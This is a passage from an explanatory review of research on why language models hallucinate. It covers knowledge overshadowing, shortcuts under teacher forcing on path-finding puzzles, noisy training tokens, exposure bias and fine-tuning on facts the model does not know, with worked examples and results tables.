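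The study also provides some evidence that low confidence can still be a warning sign. Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, made by combining common first names and surnames from different origins. Most of the models were clearly more confident about the famous people, and Ministral 8B had almost no confidence in its answers about the invented ones. However, famous people are an easy comparison because training data contains a great deal about them, and the names with mixed origins may have given weaker cues than a typical real name. For the ordinary people in the user study, GPT-4o's confidence was between its levels for the two groups.

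Two other studies examine the reverse case, the names that models invent. *NameBERT* (2026) uses 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. One concern was that a model might substitute an English name when it failed to recall a Japanese one. GPT-4o got only 33.6% of the questions right, but the mix of nationalities among its wrong names was close to the mix among the right ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked three models to say who had written academic papers and compared the invented surnames with 715,837 real ones. The ethnic mixes were again very similar, differing by 0.031 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

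These findings fit the averaging argument, since a model that has learned the right frequencies should reproduce them when it invents. But a matching overall mix is little evidence that individual answers are right. If a model gave an English name for every Japanese scientist and a Japanese name for an equal number of English ones, the mix would be exactly right even though every answer was wrong. An overall match can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. In the *NameBERT* test, GPT-4o's share of correct answers varied considerably between nationalities and was not highest for the English group, which was the largest.

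## Do common associations override what the question says?

In the surname experiments, models guessed about people they had never read about. Models also sometimes give the answer to a more common question, even though the training text contains the right fact and the question clearly identifies it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. They attribute this to "North Korea" affecting the answer so strongly that "singer" had almost no effect. They call this knowledge overshadowing and argue that it causes hallucination even when every sentence in the training text is true.

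### Pairing common facts with rare ones

Zhang and colleagues built sets of questions that share most of their words. In one set, six questions ask for the location of an event and differ only in how they describe the event. The answer to five of them is "Dubai", and the answer to the sixth is "Istanbul". If a model trained on all six answers "Dubai" to the sixth, the common answer has displaced the rare one. Kalai and colleagues' singleton bound doesn't cover this error, because the bound concerns facts that the training text leaves out.

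They varied three quantities:

- Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of common statements for each rare one, which is 5 in the example.
- Relative length, $L$, is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words and only "singer" distinguishes it, so $L$ is 7.
- Model size, $S$, is the number of weights.

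The error measure $R$ is the share of rare questions that get the common answer, divided by the share of common questions that get that answer. If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul ones, $R$ is 0.5.

For the main experiment, they trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens, so that nothing the models already knew could interfere. They built 100 sets for each popularity ratio from 2:1 to 100:1. When they changed one quantity and held the other two fixed, the error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of that quantity:

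$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters are the slopes of the lines, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the points where the lines reach zero. Going from 5 common statements to 10 adds as much error as going from 50 to 100. A straight line like this eventually passes 100%, so the law can hold only within a limited range.

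Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict the errors of models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. The average relative error of the predictions was 8.0%, so if the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would miss by 4 percentage points. That is impressive for lines fitted to random tokens. But the result for model size is less clear than the other two, because the models above 2.8 billion weights came from different families than most of the smaller ones.

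They also offer a theoretical explanation based on a bound on how badly a model can do on the common statements. The bound gets tighter as those statements become more numerous or longer. It doesn't include the error rate on the rare statements, so it is consistent with the law but doesn't prove it.

In one test, GPT-4o answered a short question correctly but got a longer version wrong. Asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, it gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When the question also described the rest of the experiment, it answered 50%, the familiar answer for a cat that starts out alive. This is a single example from an older model, but it shows a model giving a familiar answer that the question rules out.

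### The argument from two brands of shoes

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, trace such errors to next-word training itself. They imagine a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" occurs 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may then learn to put "red" after "shoes are" and disregard the brand. In their argument, training partly maximises a weighted sum of probabilities, which for this corpus is

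$$1000\,P(\text{red} \mid \text{A}) + P(\text{blue} \mid \text{B})$$

A model that always predicts "red" scores 1,000 on this sum, and one that has learned both brands scores 1,001. Even by this measure, the shortcut is not the best solution, but its score is within 0.1% of the best.

However, the log loss adds up logarithms of probabilities:

$$-1000 \log P(\text{red} \mid \text{A}) - \log P(\text{blue} \mid \text{B})$$

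A model that gives "blue" no probability loses only one point out of 1,001 in the first sum, but its loss in the second is infinite. A model that ignores the brand therefore minimizes the second sum by giving "red" a probability of 1000/1001 and "blue" 1/1001. Its loss is about 1.0 in total on the 1,000 common sentences and 6.9 on the rare one. A model that uses the brand can bring both to zero, so the shortcut adds 7.9 nats of loss (the unit for losses in natural logarithms), or 0.008 nats per sentence.

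The table repeats the calculation for less extreme ratios.

| Common sentences per rare one | Best probability of "blue" if the model ignores the brand | Total cost of ignoring the brand | Cost per sentence | Share of the cost from the rare sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 0.45 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 5.6 | 0.056 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 0.008 | 87% |

So learning the brand always lowers the log loss, but at 1,000 to 1 it lowers it only slightly, and, as in the nurse example, other changes may lower it more. This supports a milder version of Liu and colleagues' argument, in which the shortcut is a stage that training may not get past. While the model is at that stage, greedy decoding gives "red" for Brand B every time, even at 5 to 1.

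A soft target would not obviously help, because only one answer is right, as with birthdays. If the teacher model had learned to link all shoes with red, its target would be worse than the observed next word.

### Does the common answer win for good?

If the shortcut is a stage of training, more training should end it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Like Zhang and colleagues, they trained the models from scratch on random tokens. Each group of statements shared four tokens, and a fifth token determined the answer. There were 5, 25 or 100 common statements for each rare one. After every pass through the data, they tested the models on 500 common and 500 rare prompts.

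In many runs, the relative rate of wrong common answers approached 100% early in training and later fell to 0%. The models first learned to give the common answer to everything, then learned the exceptions.

Huang and colleagues also recorded how much of the total loss came from the rare statements. This share was small at first, when the models did badly on all statements, and rose as they learned the common ones. The error rate began to fall once the rare statements made up much of the remaining loss. In the shoe arithmetic, likewise, a model that has learned only the shortcut has most of its remaining loss on the exception. At that point, each rare sentence produces a much larger gradient than each common one.

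Their results complicate the log-linear law. Larger models started making the error sooner but also recovered from it sooner, so whether a larger model makes more of these errors depends on when one tests it. Models also recovered more quickly at higher popularity ratios, but this comparison is misleading because the total amount of text was fixed, so a higher ratio left room for fewer groups. With 2.6 million tokens, about 72,000 rare facts fit at a ratio of 5 to 1, but only about 4,300 at 100 to 1. The models may have recovered faster because they had fewer exceptions to learn.

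The two studies' results are still hard to reconcile, and neither study explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues say they trained each model until it converged, yet their models kept making the error. Both studies used Pythia models, and the standard setting in both was five common statements for each rare one and a relative length of 5.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, recovery was slower with more data because there were more exceptions to learn. It was also slower when they fine-tuned a model on invented facts in English than when they used the same amount of random tokens. They conclude that overshadowing persists in large pretrained models because training has not reduced the loss on rare facts enough. This is plausible, since pretraining covers an enormous variety of facts and developers stop it well before the model fits the data exactly. But they did not test this explanation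 on a full-scale training run.

### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

Outside controlled experiments, overshadowing should make models' wrong answers tend towards well-known people and places. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pattern in questions about who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia had a page on it. If popularity had no influence, one might expect a wrong answer to be more popular than the right one about half the time.

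| Questions | Accuracy of five open models | Wrong answers more popular than the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 21–72% | 48–64% |
| Song performers | 12–36% | 44–60% |
| Players' birthplaces | 4–13% | 69–79% |

The figures for films and songs are close to half, so they are weak evidence. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on films. The typical wrong director it named had pages in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the typical right one.

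GPT-3.5 clearly favored common answers for birthplaces, giving the same few cities again and again. This could happen because a common fact displaces a rare one that the model has learned, but guessing is a simpler explanation. More players come from large cities than from small towns, so a model that doesn't know a player's birthplace will be right most often if it names a large city. A model with good average probabilities should guess this way, as with surnames. Ni and colleagues could not distinguish the two explanations because they had no access to the training data.

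The link with confidence was clearer. When a model gave a wrong director or performer, it tended to be more confident if many Wikipedia articles mentioned that person together with the film or song. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, after adjusting for the popularity of each name. They were near zero for birthplaces, perhaps because few articles mention a player together with any particular city.

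### Subtracting the common answer

If a common answer merely outranks a rare one that the model has also learned, a different decoding rule might recover the rare one without further training. Zhang and colleagues propose such a rule, called CoDA. It masks the words of a prompt one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each word, to find a word that has had too little influence. Then it scores each candidate token $y$ by how much that word raises its probability:

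$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the word})$$

For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio had a probability of 0.40 with the word "African" and 0.50 without it, while an African researcher had 0.05 with it and 0.01 without it. Bengio's score is −0.22 and the other researcher's is 1.61, so the rule selects the African researcher. To keep out absurd tokens, the rule excludes any with less than 1% of the top token's probability.

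The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for two models with about 7 billion weights each.

| Test | Llama 2, greedy | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, greedy | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Documents with a swapped answer | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

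In the proverb test, the model must write a quotation that begins "Actions speak louder than" and ends in "thoughts". In the document test, it must answer from a passage in which the researchers replaced a name. The prompt contains the right answer in both tests, so the gains suggest that the models had registered it but ranked the familiar answer higher. Zhang and colleagues highlight gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 points, which are the best results from each benchmark. On the other three tasks in the proverb benchmark, the gains were between 5.5 and 9.2 points.

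CoDA had little effect on general ability. Llama 2 lost 1.8 and 1.5 points on two benchmarks and gained between 0.3 and 2.2 on three others. With CoDA, both models still got most of the proverbs and documents wrong.

### Pushing down likely falsehoods

Liu and colleagues prefer to change the model itself. Their method first asks a base model many questions of the same kind and collects the answers it most often favours. For each question, it then pairs the right answer with five wrong ones from that collection. Training combines the ordinary log loss with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the right answer relative to a wrong one. The DPO loss for one pair is

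$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi_0(\text{right})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{wrong})}{\pi_0(\text{wrong})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's current probability for an answer, $\pi_0$ is its probability before this training, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how the right answer's probability changes relative to the wrong answer's. If the right answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the wrong one falls from 0.40 to 0.04, the loss improves even though the right answer is now half as likely. The ordinary log loss corrects this by directly raising the right answer's probability.

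The results below are for PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure people, places and works.

| Model | Before | DPO only | Log loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

For the Qwen models, most of the gain came from ordinary next-word training on the right answers. Directly lowering the probability of likely falsehoods added another 8 to 10 points, which is a real benefit, although the log loss already lowers the probability of likely wrong tokens. Llama's accuracy oddly fell after training on right answers alone, which makes its large gain from the combined method harder to interpret.

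The models had also seen the test answers during training. Liu and colleagues trained them on about 13,000 PopQA questions, each repeated three times, and report results on 12,518 questions from the same set. They mention no held-out questions. The scores therefore measure how well the models memorised the facts they were taught. This is relevant to whether models can recall rare facts despite competing common ones, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way invents less about anything else.

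Before the training, Qwen3-4B had the right answer among its 50 most likely candidates for 31.6% of the questions, but ranked it first for only 13.1%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned the right answer to some questions but ranks more common answers above it. Some of the gap could be luck, because a list of 50 candidates will often include the right country, religion or genre. Liu and colleagues also report no noticeable decline in general ability after the training, but Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

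### When a colour suggests a job

A cue can also influence an answer when the question has no rare fact for it to displace. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They called this semantic leakage. The models they tested are now old, but the study is an early systematic test of irrelevant cues beyond gender and race.

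They wrote 109 prompts containing a cue, such as a colour, animal or name, and matched each with a control prompt that left the cue out. They then compared each model's continuations of the two prompts to see which was closer in meaning to the cue. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the continuation of the cued prompt was closer, with ties counting as half, so 50% means no leakage. All 13 models scored above 50% on three automatic measures of similarity. When humans judged the similarity, GPT-4o scored 71.8% and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 66.7%. GPT-4o's score means that the Continuation of the cued prompt was closer more often than the control continuation, by 44 percentage points, not that 71.8% of its continuations leaked.

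On one automatic measure, the base Llama models scored 67% to 72%, and their fine-tuned versions scored 72% to 78%. Next-word pretraining is therefore enough to produce the effect, and fine-tuning seems to strengthen it. Gonen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning rewards more specific answers.

These prompts are underspecified, so they fit the third step of the critics' argument well, in which a correlated cue fills the gap. However, writers often have a reason for mentioning that a character likes yellow, so linking the colour to the job may be a fair prediction of how such a text continues. The answers to prompts with idioms are harder to defend in this way. When a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed at home the next day because of an injury, GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle. The literal meaning of "feet" apparently influenced the answer, although the prompt used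 the word only figuratively.

### Sentence patterns that go with a topic

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* tests whether models associate a subject area with a sequence of parts of speech, such as verb, adverb, verb, rather than with particular words. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples based on Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about which country a place is in, for instance, always appeared in sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers kept the wording this vague so that no word would reveal the topic.

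They then altered the wording or put the fact into a pattern from another topic. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the instruction-tuned versions of the smallest and largest models.

| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other topic's pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
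| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

When antonyms reversed a sentence's meaning, the models still gave the original answer about as often as they did with synonyms. This is good evidence that what the sentence claimed had little effect on their answers. But the sentence pattern alone was not enough to produce the original answer, since accuracy fell sharply when random words filled the pattern.

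The drop of about 50 points with another topic's pattern is harder to interpret. The wording was so vague that the pattern was one of the few signs of which fact to give. A model that used it had learned something reliably true of its training data, and a sentence in the pattern for musical genres gave little indication that the answer should be a country.

The researchers also tested models on two tasks from a real collection of instructions. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B classified the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time with its "in-domain" templates and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. The researchers could not tell directly which templates belonged to which examples in training, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails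 with one wording will often fail with a close synonym, so lower scores on the other templates were likely whatever the cause. OLMo-2-7B also scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words in its in-domain templates. A model that relied mainly on sentence patterns should have scored high on both.

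## Is the harm in the word as target or in the word as context?

Under teacher forcing, every true word has two roles. In "The nurse said that he was tired", the word "he" is first the target that the model has to predict, and then part of the context for "was" and "tired". The critics' argument so far has concerned the word as target. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, raise an objection about the word as context. They argue that a model can use the true earlier words of an answer to predict the later ones without learning how to find the answer.

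### A puzzle with one hard step

The test is a path-finding puzzle on a path-star graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) in which several separate paths lead out from one start node. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the links between nodes, and has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

Suppose the links are 1→8, 3→9, 7→5, 9→4, 5→1 and 7→3, the start is 7 and the goal is 4. The right answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. During training, the model receives the true nodes up to each point, so it can apply the simple rule of finding the link that begins with the latest node.

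| Node to predict | Answer so far | Links that begin with the latest node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7→5 and 7→3 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | 3→9 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9 | 9→4 |

The rule gives the second and third nodes but not the first. To choose between 3 and 5, the model has to work backwards from the goal: 9 leads to 4, and 3 leads to 9.

A model that follows links but guesses the first node has a loss of 0.69 on that node and zero on the others. When it generates the path itself, it picks 5 half the time and produces 7, 5, 1, 8. Every link is real, but the path ends at the wrong node. With $d$ paths, the model is right $1/d$ of the time.

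The log loss does not favor this outcome. The correct probability of 3 is 1, so a model that solves the puzzle has a loss of zero. The averaging argument therefore still holds at the minimum, but training may not reach it.

### Why the first node gets no help

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the link-following rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the rule, its predictions for the later nodes match their targets, so those positions stop producing a gradient.

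Without the true nodes in the context, predicting the later nodes would have given the model useful practice at working backwards from the goal. Predicting 9 would take one step back, and predicting 3 would take two. With the true nodes visible, only the first node, 3, still requires working backwards, and a model that gets just one of the two steps right predicts it no better than by guessing. If a longer path took four steps and the model had ten candidate operations for each, it would have to find the one correct combination among 10,000 with no sign that it was getting closer.

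To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and evaluated them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Path lengths include the start node.

| Training method | 2 paths, 5 nodes | 2 paths, 20 nodes | 5 paths, 5 nodes | 10 paths, 5 nodes | 20 paths, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
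| Teacher forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Teacher forcing, path written backwards | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Teacher forcing never did better than guessing a path. Teacherless training replaces the true answer nodes in the context with identical dummy tokens but keeps the same one-hot targets. On the graph with five paths, this change alone raised accuracy from 19% to 99%, which is strong evidence that the context caused the failure there. But models are hard to train this way. The method failed completely on two of the graphs in the table. A small transformer trained with it learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba, a network without an attention mechanism, learned none.

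Models also solved the puzzle when they wrote the path backwards, because each node then takes a single lookup. In the last row, models trained to predict only the first node also did no better than chance, so that node is hard to predict even without the visible nodes. Showing those nodes during training removes the practice that the other targets would have provided.

Critics of next-word prediction often also argue that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per word, the chance of at least one error in 200 words is 87%. In the path puzzle, however, the model goes wrong at the first node and then makes almost no further mistakes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started GPT-2 Large on a random path, it followed that path to the end more than 99% of the time on graphs with up to ten paths.

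### The same puzzle, posed differently

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replies that the original puzzle is unusually hard to learn and that small changes make it learnable. Frydenlund trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes, but several changes led to success on small graphs:

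- Hiding some of the true answer nodes in the context, or replacing them with random ones.
- Naming any node on the right path as the goal during training, instead of always the last one.
- Mixing graphs with paths of different lengths.
- Training on branching trees and testing on the original graphs.
- Training the model at each step to rank all the remaining nodes of the answer in order, above the nodes on other paths.

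The last method replaces the usual next-token loss, but the other four keep teacher forcing.

The change to the goal is especially informative because it leaves every true node visible. In the example above, the model can copy the goal as the first node if the goal is 3, but has to search back one step if it is 9 and two steps if it is 4. The model can therefore learn the backward search one step at a time, even though the cheat still works for all the later nodes. Frydenlund concludes that models fail to learn the original puzzle because it lacks these easier subproblems, and that preventing the cheat is unnecessary.

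Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle measures planning. In one experiment, models had to begin by writing the first and last nodes of each path as a pair. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the first nodes and sort them, but they could not match a first node to the end of its path, which requires following links but not choosing between paths.

These results refute the claim that a model cannot learn such a task through next-token training, but they do not show that it learns the task well. All the methods stopped working as the graphs grew. With Bachmann and Nagarajan's original data setup, the change to the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

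### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that standard training fails on the original puzzle, but they disagree about how much this implies for other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to explain a plot twist from the preceding chapters without learning to plan one, though they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure to matter much less in complex tasks. Ordinary text probably resembles Frydenlund's mixtures more than the original puzzle, because it contains easy and hard versions of many problems, but neither study tested this.

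Later experiments support parts of both positions. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses binary trees in which the previous node no longer reveals the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% on the star graph but began to learn on these trees, as expected if the cheat was part of the problem. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, still did better.

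Predicting more tokens is not always enough, though. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted four tokens at once failed on a graph with five paths of length five, while a model that also learned the order in which upcoming tokens would appear solved it perfectly. The amount of data matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested two alternative methods and attributes their weaker results to its fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas earlier studies had given those methods new graphs in every batch.

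The puzzle also becomes much easier if the model memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues used ordinary next-token training to teach models all the individual links of one large graph and some complete paths. The models then found paths they had never seen in full, even on massive graphs. This version is closer to recalling facts, because a chatbot's knowledge is mostly in its weights.

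Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the numbers the models used to represent nodes reflected distances across the whole graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training. That could let a model choose the right first node without retracing every link. They warn that this kind of storage is approximate and may also produce false associations.

### Learning to produce something new

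Each question in the path puzzle has one right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to tasks with many right answers. In one task, a hidden graph has 5 parents with 500 children each, and every training example lists two children followed by their shared parent. The model must produce new examples of the same kind.

The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then any two of its children, which requires learning only 2,500 parent-child links. But during training, both children are already in the context when the model predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent without learning to choose one in advance. The model then has to learn which children can follow each first child. There are about 1.25 million of these ordered pairs, and the training set had 50,000 examples.

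Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training set and not repeats of one another. Fine-tuning Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, on a mixture of the ordinary and teacherless losses raised this share nearly fivefold on this task and on a similar one, finding triangles in a memorised graph. A GPT-2 model with 86 million weights gained little or nothing from teacherless training. In summarisation, a more realistic test, larger GPT-2 models produced slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but not consistently on another.

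More training data should reduce this failure, unlike the one on the path puzzle. The failure also differs from hallucination, since models trained only on the next token mostly repeated training examples, which were valid but earned no credit because they were not new. The experiment supports the claim that visible answers can weaken learning, but not that they make a model invent things.

### Noise as target and noise as context

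In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026), Yuan, Lin and colleagues separated a token's role as target from its role as context in ordinary text. They replaced about 10% of the training tokens with wrong ones and used the same replacements in three ways. In target-only training, the model had to predict the wrong token but saw the original in the context for later predictions. In context-only training, it had to predict the original token but saw the wrong one in the context for later predictions. In the third version, the wrong token was both target and context. They measured damage as the increase in log loss on clean, unseen text, compared with a model trained on clean text.

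They also compared two kinds of wrong token. Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary. Predictable replacements were words a small language model ranked between 10th and 50th for that position, so they fitted the preceding text. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) after training on 9 billion tokens. A clean model's average loss on the original tokens at such positions was 4.0.

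| Replacement | Clean model's loss on the wrong token | More damaging role | Test passages where this role did more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.4 | Target | 99.6% |
| Predictable | 6.6 | Context | 95.1% |

The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights whose pretraining Yuan and colleagues continued. So neither the target role nor the context role is always more harmful.

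The averaging argument explains the harm random words do as targets. If 10% of the targets are random words, the best-fitting model gives each true next word only about 90% of its proper probability. This raises the loss on clean text by $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. Predictable noise raises the loss less, because some of the probability given to noise goes to words that often do come next.

For errors in the context, a likely explanation is that random ones are easy to recognise. A model can learn to ignore a word that makes no sense and still rely on the others. A plausible wrong word is hard to tell from a correct one, so the model has to learn to rely less on plausible words in general.

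Another experiment fits this explanation. Yuan and colleagues removed the loss at every position with a predictable wrong token, and this repaired none of the damage. Keeping the loss but marking each wrong token in the context repaired about 40% of it. Marking random positions did not help.

The study is only indirectly relevant to the dispute. It measures log loss, not false statements, and the damage comes from wrong words, whereas the critics object to training on correct ones. But it suggests that a plausible error in the training text, such as a wrong birthplace, can do harm even if the model is never trained to predict it.

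Text written by a language model has a similar effect to predictable noise. Yuan and colleagues let a model continue human text for 32 tokens and then returned to the human text. The loss on the first human token rose by 9.6 after greedily decoded text, compared with 6.4 after random tokens. In training, generated text did less damage than random tokens when used as a target but more when used as context.

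### When the model's own words become the context

Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each word from the real text before it, but a chatbot's context also includes its own earlier output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Alansari and Luqman list it among the causes of hallucination, and *BRIDO* (2025), a study of summarisation, calls it a major source of hallucination in pretraining. *BRIDO* cites a machine translation study for this claim, but that study's evidence is more limited.

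For that study, Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on other subjects. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." They then continued training with minimum risk training, in which the model samples several complete translations and training minimises their average error:

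$$R = \sum_y \tilde P(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y)$$

Here $\tilde P$ is the model's probability for translation $y$ of source sentence $x$, rescaled so that the sampled translations add up to 1, and $\Delta$ is the translation's error compared with a human one. Suppose one translation has an error of 0.2 and a probability of 0.3, and another has an error of 0.9 and a probability of 0.7. The average error is 0.69. Swapping the probabilities would lower it to 0.41. Because the model learns from its own translations, the method avoids exposure bias. (Some researchers now use rewards for a model's own output during pretraining too.)

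The table gives the percentage of translations of non-medical text that are hallucinated. Beam size is the number of partial translations the program keeps while it searches for the most probable full translation.

| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| Log loss, then minimum risk | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Log loss with label smoothing | 27 | 33 | 39 |
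| Log loss with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations at every beam size. Label smoothing, which softens the target, had little effect alone. But the subject of the text mattered far more than the training method. On medical text, the models trained with the log loss hallucinated in only 1–2% of cases, although they had the same exposure bias.

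Wang and Sennrich explain this by comparing the probabilities a model gave to correct translations and to unrelated medical sentences. Outside medicine, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally likely, so a bad start rarely led to lower probabilities later. On medical text, the model favored the right opening words much more strongly.

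The experiment cannot fully isolate exposure bias, because minimum risk training changes both the context and the scoring. Wang and Sennrich conclude only that exposure bias is partly to blame.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested how context leads to errors by placing false statements, such as a wrong capital city, in texts and then asking models about them. They compared Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, which does not but was trained on the same data. With 2.8 billion weights each, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. With 1.4 billion weights each and longer texts, the rates were 96% and 29%. The effect of a false word in the context therefore depends on more than the training data and the one-hot target. However, the prompts used worked examples to instruct the models to answer only from the text, so a model that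 repeated the falsehood was following instructions.

Their second experiment tests something closer to exposure bias. They took 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models, corrected the first false fact in each and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing the first false fact with a different false one lowered it about as much, so the drop doesn't show that the first mistake caused the later ones. When Sadi and colleagues asked separately for the fact the model had first got wrong, with no earlier mistake in the context, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases, so nearly all of the first errors came from missing knowledge.

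## Does fine-tuning on correct answers the model does not know cause invention?

Nobody can list all the facts a model has learned from pretraining. But in fine-tuning, researchers can test what a base model already knows and then choose which correct answers to train it on. By 2023, several researchers suspected that training a model on correct answers it does not know could teach it to invent answers. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks where Benedict is and gives the right answer, Hubbard County, but the base model never learned this. The log loss still rewards the model for naming a specific place. After thousands of such examples, the model might learn to answer without any basis, even though every answer it trained on was true.

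### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, an older Google base model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, then sorted the questions into four categories.

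| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its test accuracy was lower.

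Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped at the peak, but it clearly helped after 50 passes. So the harm came from learning the unknown facts, and stopping early mostly avoided it. A simple formula fitted the test accuracy, in per cent, well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

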